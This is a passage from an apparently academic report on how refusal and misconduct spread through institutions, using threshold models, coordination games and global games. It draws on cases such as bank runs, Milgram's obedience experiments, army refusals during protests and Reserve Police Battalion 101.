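The test adds up, for each member, the influence of the k colleagues who affect him most. If every member's total is below his net threshold, no group of k people or fewer can win over anyone else. Suppose a clerk's net threshold is 1.5 and her four colleagues influence her by 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The two strongest influences add up to 1.4, so no two colleagues can move her, but the three strongest add up to 1.6, which is enough.

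Both directions of the proof are short. If the k most influential colleagues cannot get anyone to join in the first round, nothing has changed by the second round, so nobody joins then either. If they can get somebody to join, those k people are a group that spreads the conduct. The test therefore does not require simulating a cascade.

Failing the test shows only that at least one more person might join. The ten soldiers from the first section fail it for a group of one whether their refusals stop at five or reach nine, because the instigator prompts two others to refuse in both cases. Passing the test guarantees that nothing will spread, but the test is much less useful for predicting a system-wide refusal.

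Some colleagues may reduce the pressure on a member, for example because their misconduct brings in inspectors. Harris and Topaz show that this improves the guarantee only by removing those colleagues' own influence, because the most dangerous group of k people would not include them.

They also prove that an institution cannot always be both well coordinated and safe. Suppose it works properly only if, for every member, some group of at most four colleagues can together exert an influence of 1. The strongest three of those four must then have an influence of at least 0.75, and the strongest two at least 0.5. If the most easily moved member has a net threshold of 0.6, some group of three can move him however the institution is arranged. The institution can protect him from every pair, but only if the influence is spread evenly enough. A supervisor who supplied all of it could move him alone.

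In general, if coordination requires a combined influence Λ from at most r colleagues, a group of k people can put a pressure of at least

Λ × k/r if k is less than r, and Λ otherwise

on every member. A safe design exists exactly when this is below the lowest net threshold. An institution can therefore tolerate larger disturbances if it spreads influence across many colleagues. The result assumes that coordination and harmful conduct spread through the same relationships. If people followed a colleague's instructions about schedules but ignored his misconduct, the institution could be both coordinated and safe.

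Harris and Topaz also found that close-knit groups can make an institution less stable. In one of their examples, each new offender in group A would bring in 0.6 others if the group were alone, and each in group B would bring in 1.3. If people in both groups direct half their influence at the other group, the combined figure is 0.95 and outbreaks die out. If they direct 80 per cent of it within their own group, the figure rises to about 1.09 and outbreaks grow. The change happens when the share kept within the group reaches about 65 per cent. This is consistent with Morris, because his cohesive group is hard to influence from outside, whereas offending spreads easily among the members of group B. Separating the groups protects A but removes the calmer colleagues who had been restraining B.

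### When the spreading act is refusal

The mathematics does not depend on whether the act is harmful, so a railway could apply the same test to refusal. The pressure from rules and incentives would become whatever already inclines drivers to refuse, such as a bad roster, and the net threshold would be the extra push they need from colleagues. Harris and Topaz assume that people never stop once they start, which is often false of refusals. The guarantee still holds as long as no driver's refusal makes others less likely to refuse. In that case, if k refusers cannot get anyone else to refuse while all of them keep refusing, they cannot do so after some have gone back to work.

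Because of this trade-off, a commander who weakens his men's influence on each other so that refusal cannot spread also makes them harder to coordinate. But close ties do not reliably lead men to refuse criminal orders. Harris and Topaz cite Christopher Browning's study of a German police battalion in the Second World War, where conformity and peer pressure helped draw ordinary men into mass killings. The same ties could have spread refusal if enough men had refused early. Whether participation or refusal spreads depends on who starts and on the men's thresholds for each.

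The model fits refusal less well in assuming that colleagues who are not behaving harmfully exert no pressure. A soldier who is thinking of refusing may feel strong pressure from comrades who are obeying. Watts's and Morris's thresholds allow for this because they are shares of a person's contacts. An analyst using Harris and Topaz's test would have to include the pressure to obey in each person's net threshold and revise that threshold as colleagues changed sides.

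Estimating the influences is a bigger problem. Harris and Topaz say their results will not become working diagnostics until somebody can measure thresholds, pressures and influences in real institutions. Among 100 people, there are 9,900 possible influences of one person on another. An organisation chart would show some of the likely ones but miss friendships, which may matter more when people decide whether to disobey.

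A network of friends may also be the wrong one to measure. The driver in the previous section who would refuse once 199 others had done so wanted protection from punishment, which depends on the total number of refusers, not on whether he knows them. One reliable report that 199 drivers had refused would be enough, even if it came from a stranger and none of his friends had refused. Before anyone has refused, he would also need to know that other drivers had heard the same call to refuse and expected him to act on it. Centola and Macy's case for overlapping ties is therefore strongest when people want the approval of those around them or do not trust reports that others have refused.

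## Refusal as a game: when everyone reasons about everyone else

A driver who wants 199 colleagues to refuse with him may have to decide before any of them has refused, like the soldiers who must fire on the count of three. He has to guess what the others will do, knowing that they are also trying to guess what he will do.

Suppose a volley by a company of 100 soldiers will fail if at least 60 of them refuse to fire. A soldier who fires gets 0 whether or not the volley fails. A soldier who refuses loses 0.4, because of the risk of punishment, but gains 1 if the volley fails. If he expects everyone else to refuse, he does better by refusing, which leaves him with 0.6. If he expects everyone else to fire, he fires, because refusing would leave him with −0.4. Either expectation comes true if everybody holds it. This coordination game therefore has two equilibria, one in which all comply and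 one in which all refuse, and the payoffs don't determine which will happen. Every soldier has a threshold of 59 other refusals, so Granovetter's calculation, which starts with nobody refusing, finds only the equilibrium in which all comply.

Granovetter gave two reasons for preferring thresholds to game-theoretic accounts of crowds. First, the psychologist Roger Brown had reduced events such as a stampede from a burning theatre to a two-person game, with each individual playing against everyone else combined. That works only if everyone has the same preferences, and the mathematics becomes very difficult when many players want different things. Second, game theorists usually assumed that everyone decides at once, so Richard Berk had to explain the outcome of a riot entirely by what happened before anyone rioted. Thresholds avoid both problems. Game theorists have since dealt with varied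 preferences and repeated decisions, but this required strong assumptions about how well people reason.

The soldiers' payoffs also rest on the questionable assumption that only those who refuse gain when the order fails. If everyone gained, each might leave the refusing to the others, like the workers offered overtime. Gieczewski and Kocak (2023), in *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles*, note that most formal models of protest avoid this problem by giving participants a private benefit or a feeling of satisfaction, although private benefits rarely reach millions of protesters. In a field experiment in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some university students how many fellow students planned to join an anti-government march. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had guessed became less likely to march. The march was lawful and fairly safe,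 so numbers mattered less for protection than they would in a mutiny. Still, the result suggests that not every collective refusal is a coordination game.

### Knowing that others know

People usually try to settle on one equilibrium by talking. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) argues that they need common knowledge of the message, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know he knows it, and so on. Suppose someone leaves a leaflet calling for refusal on every soldier's bunk. A soldier who has read it will still fire if he thinks the others haven't, or if he thinks they have but believe he hasn't. Reading the leaflet aloud on parade would create common knowledge in a way that private copies don't. Chwe uses common knowledge to explain the power of rallies and public ceremonies, and suggests that it is why censors are usually hardest on public communication.

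The earlier article *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999) applies the idea to networks. People in this model learn the thresholds of those they talk to, and they act only if they are certain that enough others will. When several outcomes are possible, they reach the one with the most participants. Chwe counts the person deciding as part of the threshold, so a threshold of three in the article is a threshold of two in this report.

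His best example has four people, who could be clerks with orders to destroy some files. Each will refuse if two others do. Ann and Cara each talk to Bob and Dan, but Ann and Cara don't talk to each other, and neither do Bob and Dan, so the links form a square. Ann knows that she, Bob and Dan are all willing to refuse in a group of three. But she knows nothing about Cara, who might never be willing to refuse. In that case, Bob and Dan would each know of only one other willing person, Ann, and would comply. Ann can't rule this out, so she complies, and the other three reason in the same way. Nobody refuses, even though all four know that enough people are willing.

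If Cara talks to Ann instead of to Dan, there are still four links, but Ann, Bob and Cara form a triangle with Dan attached to it, which Chwe calls a kite. Each member of the triangle knows that the other two are willing and that they know this about each other, so all three refuse. Dan complies because he talks only to Ann and can't be sure that a second person will refuse.

Even somebody who knows everyone's threshold may comply. Chwe also considers three people, each of whom would refuse if at least one other did. One of them has learned the thresholds of the other two, who know only their own. He knows that all three are willing, but the other two comply because neither can be sure that anyone else would refuse. He knows this too, so he also complies. A union official who surveyed the drivers in secret would be in much the same position until he published the results.

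Talking can also close the gaps that stop a cascade. The ten soldiers' refusals stopped at five because the next two men each needed six. If those two tell each other so, each can count on the five existing refusals plus the other man's, so they refuse together and the cascade continues to nine. Similarly, Granovetter's second crowd would produce a hundred rioters instead of one if its two members with a threshold of 2 talked to each other. Chwe concludes that the extreme sensitivity in Granovetter's results depends heavily on the assumption that communication never goes both ways. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) describes refusal as moving through stages, from initial adopters to late ones. The network helps refusal spread by letting people in each stage learn about the earlier stages and by creating common knowledge within each stage.

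This gives a second reason why overlapping friendships might help refusal spread, besides Centola and Macy's argument that people want to hear from several sources. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that applicants for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a risky campaign to register black voters in Mississippi, were more likely to take part if they had a close friend among the other applicants. Acquaintances made no difference, and McAdam attributed this to the greater influence of close friends. Chwe offers a different explanation, which is that close friends tend to have friends in common, so they know what the others know. He suggests asking participants whether their friends who took part knew one another, which would help to separate the two explanations. His simulations also suggest that close ties work better than scattered ones when thresholds are low. The reverse is true when thresholds are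 high, because a small circle of friends can't reassure someone who needs half the workforce to join in.

By requiring certainty, the model probably makes refusal too hard, since many people would act on a good chance. It also assumes that people report their thresholds honestly, but someone who suspected an informer would not. Barbera and Jackson (2019), in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, find that learning from others can help or hinder an uprising, depending partly on what people believed beforehand. If 70 per cent of drivers are willing, 60 per cent are needed and everyone knows both figures, the willing drivers can all refuse. If each driver instead relied on asking three colleagues, some willing drivers would happen to ask three loyal ones and be discouraged from refusing.

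### How a little doubt leaves only one outcome

If everyone knows exactly how many refusals it takes to defeat an order, both equilibria are possible, but a small amount of doubt about that number can eliminate one of them. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 for what they called global games, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the method to currency crises in 1998. The version below follows *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007).

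An order has strength s and fails if the share of people refusing is at least s. A person who refuses gets a payoff of 1 − c if the order fails and −c if it succeeds, while a person who complies gets 0. If s is zero or less, the order fails even if nobody refuses. If s is above 1, it succeeds even if everyone refuses. If s is in between and people know its value, they may all refuse or all comply.

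Now let each person see s with a private error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and people have no other information about s. The calculation has three steps.

1. Assume that people refuse if their estimate is below some cutoff x*. When the true strength is s, the share refusing is Φ((x* − s)/σ), where Φ is again the area under the bell curve. This share falls as s rises, so there is one strength s* at which it equals the share needed:

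 s* = Φ((x* − s*)/σ).

 The order fails if s is at or below s*.

2. A person whose estimate is exactly x* must be indifferent between refusing and complying. Refusing pays on average the chance that the order fails minus c, so that chance must equal c:

 Φ((s* − x*)/σ) = c.

3. The bell curve is symmetrical, so Φ((x* − s*)/σ) is 1 − c. By the first step, it is also s*. Therefore

 s* = 1 − c.

With c = 0.4, the order fails whenever its strength is 0.6 or less. The table shows how many people refuse if σ is 0.05, which makes the cutoff x* about 0.613.

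| Strength of the order | Share refusing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | fails |
| 0.55 | 89% | fails |
| 0.60 | 60% | only just fails |
| 0.65 | 23% | succeeds |
| 0.70 | 4% | succeeds |

A modest difference in strength is enough to turn almost complete refusal into almost complete obedience, even though nobody has seen anyone else decide. When the errors are smaller, an even smaller difference has the same effect.

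The reasoning of the person at the cutoff helps explain this result. He has no idea whether his estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so he thinks the share with lower estimates, who will refuse, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Morris and Shin (2000) call such beliefs "diffuse". If he thinks the order's strength is about 0.6, he sees a 40 per cent chance that more than 60 per cent will refuse, which just covers his cost of 0.4. At a strength of 0.7, the chance would be only 30 per cent, so he would comply.

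The three steps assumed that people use a cutoff. In his lecture notes *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, Angeletos (2004) proves that careful reasoning rules out any other behaviour. Someone with an estimate below 0.013 will refuse whatever he expects others to do, because there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the order would fail even if nobody refused. Everyone can work this out and so knows that an order with a strength of up to about 0.08 will fail. People with estimates below 0.095 will then refuse too, which defeats orders with a strength of up to about 0.15, and so on. The same argument works downwards from people who are sure to comply because their estimates are above 1.013. The two arguments meet at the cutoff of 0.613.

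When an order's strength is between 0.6 and 1, people comply even though the order would fail and each of them would be better off by 0.6 if they all refused. They comply because none of them can be sure enough that the others will refuse. A commander can enlarge this range by making punishment harsher. Raising c from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the critical strength from 0.6 to 0.5, so orders with strengths between 0.5 and 0.6 now succeed, but no others are saved.

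The prediction requires people to follow a long chain of reasoning, or at least behave as if they had. They must also think there is some chance, however small, that the order will fail by itself. Without that belief, nobody has a reason to refuse unless others do, so the upward chain of reasoning never starts and complete obedience remains an equilibrium.

### What a public announcement changes

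Suppose that everyone also sees the same public report of the order's strength, perhaps in a newspaper. Like the private estimates, it contains a random error. Angeletos shows that there is sure to be a single equilibrium only if

σ / τ² ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51,

where σ is the standard deviation of the private errors and τ that of the public one. With private errors of 0.05, there can be several equilibria once τ falls below about 0.14. The public report can therefore restore the old uncertainty even when it is nearly three times less accurate than what each person knows privately.

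The effect can be very large. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the cost of refusing is 0.4, as before, and the reported strength is 0.6. Angeletos's equations then have two stable solutions. In one, the order fails at any strength up to about 0.99, and in the other it fails only up to about 0.004. With these errors, both kinds of solution exist when the reported strength is between roughly 0.41 and 0.70. Below that range people refuse unless their private estimates are very high, and above it they comply unless their estimates are very low.

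A public report has this power because people know that everyone else has seen it. With only private estimates, a person at the cutoff can't tell what the others believe. A shared report makes their beliefs much easier to predict, so he can refuse with some confidence if he expects them to treat 0.6 as a reason to refuse, or obey if he expects them to treat it as a reason to obey. Better public information improves an outside observer's estimate of the order's strength, but once that information is precise enough, the observer also has to know which equilibrium people expect, which he can't infer from the order's strength.

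### Trying again after a refusal fails

In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can refuse an order repeatedly while its strength stays the same. If the first attempt fails, everyone learns that the order is stronger than the first cutoff. They then know it won't fail without refusals, so nobody refusing again is always an equilibrium. If people learn nothing more, that is the only equilibrium. Further private information can make another attempt possible, particularly if people were cautious in the first attempt because they believed the order was strong. Periods when refusal can't happen may then alternate with periods when it can but need not. The strength of an order may therefore predict whether it will eventually fail, but not when.

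The chance of a second attempt can also discourage the first. In Gieczewski and Kocak's simplest example, two people succeed only if both act, as when two officials can block a policy only by refusing together. Suppose each official loses 10 by refusing and gains about 30 if they succeed, but each sees a slightly different estimate of the value of success. Each refuses if his estimate is at or above a cutoff, and an official exactly at the cutoff thinks there is an even chance that the other will refuse. With only one opportunity, the cutoff is 20, because half of 20 equals the 10 he loses by refusing. Both therefore refuse, and each ends up with a net gain of about 20.

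If they have a second opportunity a year later, the same gain of 20 would be worth 18 in today's terms. Refusing today risks losing 10 by refusing alone, while waiting seems to offer a safe 18. The cutoff for refusing today rises to 38, so they wait. The extra opportunity leaves each of them with 18 instead of 20. Gieczewski and Kocak call this collective procrastination. Their example suggests that a deadline could make refusal more likely even if the order and its penalties stay the same.

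### When the regime's own agents are coordinating too

An order to suppress a protest can meet refusal from two groups at once. Citizens may refuse to go home, and police may refuse to make them. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model both. Each citizen wants to rebel only if the regime will fall, and each of the regime's agents wants to stay loyal only if it will survive. The regime survives if

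s + λE > R,

where s is its strength without its agents, E is the share of agents who stay loyal, R is the share of citizens who rebel, and λ measures the agents' importance relative to the citizens'.

If people have only private information about s, the reasoning of the previous example applies to both groups. At the critical strength, a share 1 − c of citizens rebel and a share 1 − d of agents stay loyal, where c is the citizens' cost of rebelling and d is the agents' cost of loyalty. The critical strength is therefore

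s* = (1 − c) − λ(1 − d).

With both costs at 0.4 and λ at 0.5, s* is 0.3. Almost all the agents desert and almost all the citizens rebel when the regime's strength is slightly below s*, but hardly anyone does either when it is slightly above. Each agent who deserts has acted on a separate estimate of whether the regime would last, though they may all seem to have lost their nerve together.

The regime can lower s* by punishing citizens more or by rewarding its agents better. Raising c by 0.1 brings s* down to 0.2, whereas lowering d by 0.1 brings it down only to 0.25. If λ were above 1, rewarding the agents would lower s* more. Tyson and Smith also find that harsher punishment for citizens makes agents more loyal, because they expect fewer citizens to rebel, and that better rewards for agents deter citizens, because they expect more agents to stay loyal.

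Public news moves both groups' cutoffs by the same amount, even if the agents have much better private information. A police officer may know that reports of the regime's weakness are exaggerated and still desert because he expects the crowd to believe them. A leader therefore can't secure his agents' loyalty just by reassuring them in private. Tyson and Smith add that several equilibria are more likely when a regime relies heavily on its agents. These results are theoretical, and testing them would require knowing what agents believed before they deserted.

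### Depositors and creditors who refuse to wait

A bank depends on its depositors leaving their money in it. In 1983, the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how a sound bank could fail because depositors expected it to. In a simplified example, a bank has 100 depositors with £1 each and has lent out all the money. Each pound lent will be worth £1.50 in a year, but only 80p if the bank sells the loans today. Each depositor gets £1.50 if everyone waits. But if everyone else demands £1 now, the bank can pay only the first 80, and a depositor who waits gets nothing.

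Both outcomes are equilibria. If w people withdraw, the bank has to sell w/0.8 of its loans, and the rest are worth at least £1 to each person who waits as long as w is no more than 57. The tipping point is therefore 57 withdrawals, and a depositor should run if she expects more than that and wait otherwise. She may run even if she is certain that the loans are good, unlike the banks that copied each other's refusals to lend because the others might be better informed.

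Diamond and Dybvig's model does not predict which outcome will occur. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner (2005) added small private errors in what depositors know about the bank's loans, and found a single cutoff in the loans' prospects below which depositors run. In part of that range, the bank would have survived if they had waited. Once a bank has run out of money, each extra person in the queue makes running less worthwhile, because each runner is less likely to be paid. Their proof had to deal with this complication, which may not arise when people refuse orders. They also found that promising more to people who withdraw early makes a run more likely.

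Lenders to companies and governments face a similar choice when a loan falls due and the borrower asks them to renew it. Angeletos and colleagues interpret their model as describing this choice. If too few lenders renew, the borrower goes bankrupt, and those who renewed lose the most.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, was unusually fast. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise new capital. According to the Federal Reserve's review, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so nearly all of the money was at risk if its owners were slow to withdraw it. Many depositors were start-ups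 with the same investors, some of whom advised them to withdraw their money.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank may have been a coordination failure, or depositors may simply have discovered that the bank was weak. Erica Jiang and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 10 per cent of American banks had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, but only 1 per cent relied more on uninsured deposits. Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner (2024) used payments data to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023. These banks tended to have weak balance sheets, but many equally weak banks had no run. The banks that suffered runs were also more likely to have publicly traded shares. This pattern fits a global game with public information. Weakness made a run possible, and a visible signal such as a falling share price may have helped to start it. However, the runs came mainly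 from a small number of large depositors, and a few finance directors who telephone each other are closer to Chwe's triangle than to a crowd of strangers with private estimates.

### Pledges that bind only when enough people sign

Deposit insurance prevents runs by making it safe to leave money in the bank whatever other depositors do. A conditional pledge similarly makes it safe to sign up for a refusal. Each person promises to refuse, but the promise takes effect only if a set number of people sign. If too few sign, nobody refuses, and nobody suffers for having signed as long as the list stays secret.

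The ten soldiers could get from five refusals to nine with such a pledge if it took effect at seven signatures. A man who needs to see six refusals can sign safely, because the pledge commits him to refuse only alongside at least six others. Seven men have thresholds of six or lower, so seven can sign. The other two willing men join once they see those seven refuse. A pledge that took effect at six signatures could fail, because the men who need six others would risk having only five. An organiser who sets a low target to make success look easier may therefore put off people he needs.

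In general, a pledge can safely succeed at k signatures if at least k people have thresholds below k. It can help a group reach an existing equilibrium that a cascade starting with no refusals would never reach, but it can't create a new one, so no pledge would bring in the tenth soldier.

Some American states have written a pledge of this kind into law. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote for president, regardless of their own state's result. The promise takes effect only when members hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. Maine joined in April 2024, bringing the total to 209. A state gives up nothing by joining before the threshold is reached, so it has no reason to wait for the others.

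Don't Pay UK tried the same approach with household energy bills in 2022. The campaign asked people to pledge to cancel their direct debits on 1 October, when typical bills were due to rise to about £3,500 a year, on condition that a million others signed. Around 200,000 had signed by then. In September the government had announced that it would hold typical bills to about £2,500, which reduced the benefit of refusing and probably raised many people's thresholds. The campaign's public running total may also have hurt it, because it made the shortfall of 800,000 common knowledge along with the 200,000 pledges. Unlike the states, a household that signed could still have kept paying if the total had reached a million, so a cautious signatory had to consider how many of the others would keep their word.

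## Refusing orders: evidence from experiments, armed forces and strikes

To test whether refusals spread as a threshold model predicts, researchers have to compare how similar people act when nobody else refuses with how they act when several others do. Historians can rarely make this comparison because each mutiny happens only once, but experimenters can make it by hiring actors to refuse.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments on obedience at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. In the baseline version, the teacher worked alone and could hear the learner crying out in the next room. Of 40 participants, 25 continued to 450 volts and 15 refused at some point. In another version, there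 were three teachers, two of them actors. One actor refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter urged the real participant to carry on without them. Only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most with 40 participants and some with 20. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, with a total of 740 participants, to see which features affected obedience. After adjusting for the other features, they found that the presence of two defiant peers cut the odds of full obedience to about a twelfth. The table shows some of the versions they compared.

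| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Two other teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Another teacher gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |

The first two rows give two points on a threshold distribution. About 38 per cent of people refused when nobody else did, and 90 per cent refused after two others had. If ten such people had to give the shocks side by side, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least two would refuse unprompted, and most of the others would then follow. The refusal would probably take longer than in Milgram's experiment, because the actors stopped early and some who refused alone kept giving shocks for much longer first.

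These figures do not show whether people respond to the number of refusers or to their share, because the participant had only two fellow teachers and both refused. Two refusals among twenty might have had much less effect. The fourth row also suggests caution, because hardly anyone whose job was to read the questions refused, and most people in a large organisation do jobs more like that than like giving the shocks.

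Researchers also disagree about how to read Milgram's data. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four standard prompts in the published procedure. Many participants doubted that the situation was real, and Milgram's own notes suggest that some versions were hard to take seriously. If a participant thought the shocks were fake, his continuing to 450 volts is weak evidence that he would obey a harmful order. The samples were also small. In one version 26 of 40 participants obeyed fully, compared with 20 of 40 in another that differed only in the actors. But the effect of defiant peers was more than three times as large as that difference, so chance and casting are unlikely to explain it.

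### Groups that could talk to each other

Milgram's participants had little chance to discuss their doubts with people who shared them. William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina gave groups that chance in *Encounters with Unjust Authority* (1982). They invited groups of about nine strangers to a hotel in Michigan, supposedly to discuss community standards for a consulting firm. The topic was a petrol station manager whom an oil company had dismissed, officially for living with a woman he was not married to. He had also publicly criticised the company's prices and was now suing it.

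A coordinator filmed the discussion and told some members to argue as if the manager's behaviour offended them, then gave more members the same instruction as the session went on. At the end, he asked everyone to sign an affidavit that would let the firm edit the recordings and use them in court. In 16 of the 33 groups, every member refused to sign. In a minority of groups, most members signed. The researchers had planned to run 80 groups but stopped early because the sessions distressed people.

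The first objectors usually began by asking a question rather than refusing. Some asked whether the court would know that they had been told what to say, and one asked the coordinator to leave the camera running while he gave his instructions. Such questions carried little risk, but they showed everyone in the room that somebody had doubts. Gamson and colleagues argued that the questions also helped members agree that the firm was treating them, and the manager, unjustly.

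Independent decisions cannot easily explain these results. For half of all groups of nine to refuse unanimously, each person would need about a 93 per cent chance of refusing, and a majority would then sign in fewer than one group in 4,000. Something must therefore have made members of the same group behave alike. Conversation is an obvious possible cause, but the coordinator may also have been more provocative in some sessions than in others. In either case, the affidavit came after a long discussion, so members could learn what the others intended before anyone had to sign. This is closer to Chwe's groups, in which people learn one another's thresholds, than to a crowd in which people watch refusals add up.

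### Who refuses when an army refuses

Soldiers can disobey in several ways. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) distinguishes deserters, who leave to avoid danger, from mutineers, who stay and confront their superiors with demands. Defectors leave to join the government's opponents, and coup leaders try to take over the state. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without doing any of these things.

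Thresholds should matter most for mutinies, because a soldier can desert alone but needs others to mutiny. One defection can also lead to others, because soldiers prefer not to fight on the losing side. Earlier studies had found more defections in armies that rulers had split into rival units to prevent coups. Dworschak found fewer defections where governments had divided their forces so that each could specialise in a different task. He attributes this partly to better training and equipment, which make soldiers more confident of defeating an uprising.

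Commanders can also refuse on behalf of everyone below them. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied 40 occasions between 1946 and 2014 when mostly peaceful protesters demanded the removal of an authoritarian ruler and the police could not contain them. The army used large-scale violence in 19 cases and seized power in 6. In the other 15 it declined to use such force, and either stayed in barracks or openly supported the protesters. The ruler fell within a year in 13 of those 15 cases, but also in 12 of the 19 in which the army attacked.

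These are decisions by armies as institutions, which Croissant and colleagues separate from desertions by individual soldiers. The distinction matters for threshold models because soldiers can hold their fire without refusing an order. If a general keeps 10,000 troops in their barracks, none of them fires on the crowd, but perhaps none of them had to refuse an order either. Counting the soldiers who did not fire would suggest an enormous cascade, even though only a few senior officers influenced one another.

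In 1989, military resistance varied across the Warsaw Pact in who resisted and when. In Czechoslovakia, both commanders and subordinates resisted before the government made any concessions to the opposition. In Romania, the resistance at that stage came from subordinates. Commanders and subordinates also resisted in Bulgaria and East Germany, but only after their governments had made concessions. Concessions could be a shared cause of resistance, since they show every soldier at once that the government may not last.

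Romania comes closest to a refusal that spread upwards. Its army fired on crowds in Timișoara on 17 December and changed sides five days later, on the day the defence minister died. Many soldiers believed that the regime had killed him for refusing to have protesters shot. But the change was sudden and followed news that reached the whole army, so it is hard to say how much earlier disobedience in the ranks contributed.

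### Seven armies that refused and three that obeyed

*Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) looked for conditions that distinguish armies that refuse from armies that obey by comparing ten cases between 2000 and 2011 in which a president ordered the army to suppress huge, mostly non-violent protests. The armies of Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt refused, while those of Bolivia, Iran and Bahrain obeyed.

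All seven armies that refused thought that suppressing protests was not a proper job for soldiers. Six saw themselves as serving the people or the nation rather than the government, and all seven were at least partly dissatisfied with their pay, equipment or other material conditions. The three that obeyed had no such complaints and accepted the task as part of their role. Conditions like these affect much of an army at once, so they look more like shared causes of refusal than steps in a cascade. The law seems to have made less difference. In Georgia, Egypt and Ecuador, the law gave the president some grounds for using the army, but the armies still refused.

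In Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine, however, the refusal of some units did affect others. These armies were already divided, and some units were at first prepared to carry out the president's orders. They stood down when they realised that they might have to fight fellow soldiers who opposed the crackdown. This fits a threshold model, although the units refused because obedience had become more dangerous, not because of safety in numbers. Each refusal increased the risk of a battle within the army, so a commander could join the refusal without agreeing with it.

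The same study found no sign that such divisions affected the decision in Tunisia, Argentina or Ecuador, and in Egypt the high command contained dissent. Governments also contained it in the three countries whose armies obeyed. In Bolivia, at least one frontline soldier was shot for refusing orders. Pion-Berlin and colleagues looked for evidence that one country's army had followed another's example, but could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

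The researchers associated five conditions with refusal, but their comparison of ten cases cannot show which ones mattered, because the armies that obeyed had none of them. Some of the evidence about motives also comes from what armies said while they were refusing. Egypt's high command, for example, declared that it recognised the people's rights and would not use force against them. That statement was partly an announcement of the refusal, not just an explanation of it. The outcome in Egypt is also open to dispute, since Croissant and colleagues classify the army's behaviour in 2011 as a coup.

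### A refusal that stopped at about a dozen men

On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp ordered the roughly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 to round up the Jewish inhabitants of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, send the men of working age to a labour camp and shoot the rest. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), one man stepped forward, and his company commander began to berate him. Trapp silenced the commander, and ten or twelve others stepped forward. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

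The first refusal may have prompted the others, but the refusals stopped at between 2 and 3 per cent of the battalion. In the model's terms, too few of the remaining men had thresholds low enough to join. That only restates what happened, so it is more useful to ask which of the usual reasons for joining a refusal were missing.

Trapp had offered to excuse the men and had protected the first one who accepted, so fear of punishment probably did not hold most of them back. If they had been waiting for enough others to make refusal safe, his offer should have produced far more refusals. But they had only moments to decide, and several later said they had not had time to think. Each man who stepped out also left more of the killing to his comrades, and many would have seen this as letting them down. More refusals might therefore have made it harder for the next man to leave.

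Others dropped out after the shooting had begun. They asked their sergeants for different duties, hid in the village or slipped away. Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads did so. Because many of them left individually and tried not to be noticed, their comrades could not easily count them and were less likely to follow their example.

Most of this evidence comes from interrogations in the 1960s, when the men had good reason to present themselves as reluctant. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argued that most of the killers believed killing Jews was right. Counting the men who stepped forward cannot settle this disagreement, because a man who approved of the killing would have stayed in line, and so would a man who would have refused only if half the battalion had done so.

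In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the student protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and his troops advanced on the city under other officers. Croissant and colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no intact unit joined the opposition, and soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people in and around Tiananmen Square. A general can keep his army in its barracks only while his subordinates take orders from him. To stop the advance, Xu's refusal would have had to spread to the officers who could replace him, but it did not.

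### Chicago in 1886

Strikes leave better records than mutinies. In May 1886, workers across the United States went on strike for an eight-hour day. In Chicago, 66,000 people struck on Saturday 1 May and the following Monday. In *Positive Feedback in Collective Mobilization*, Biggs (2003) asked why so many joined when conditions had changed so little. He used unemployment, pay, prices and national politics to predict how many American workers would strike each year from 1881 to 1936. Based on these factors, 1886 should have had slightly fewer strikers than an average year.

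Biggs argues that workers organised because others had already done so. Membership of the Knights of Labor, the largest labour organisation in the country, rose tenfold in Chicago in the year to July 1886. The date of the strike came from a resolution that about two dozen trade unionists had passed in 1884 without the money or authority to enforce it. As late as December 1885, even supporters of the campaign expected only some of the stronger unions to win shorter hours.

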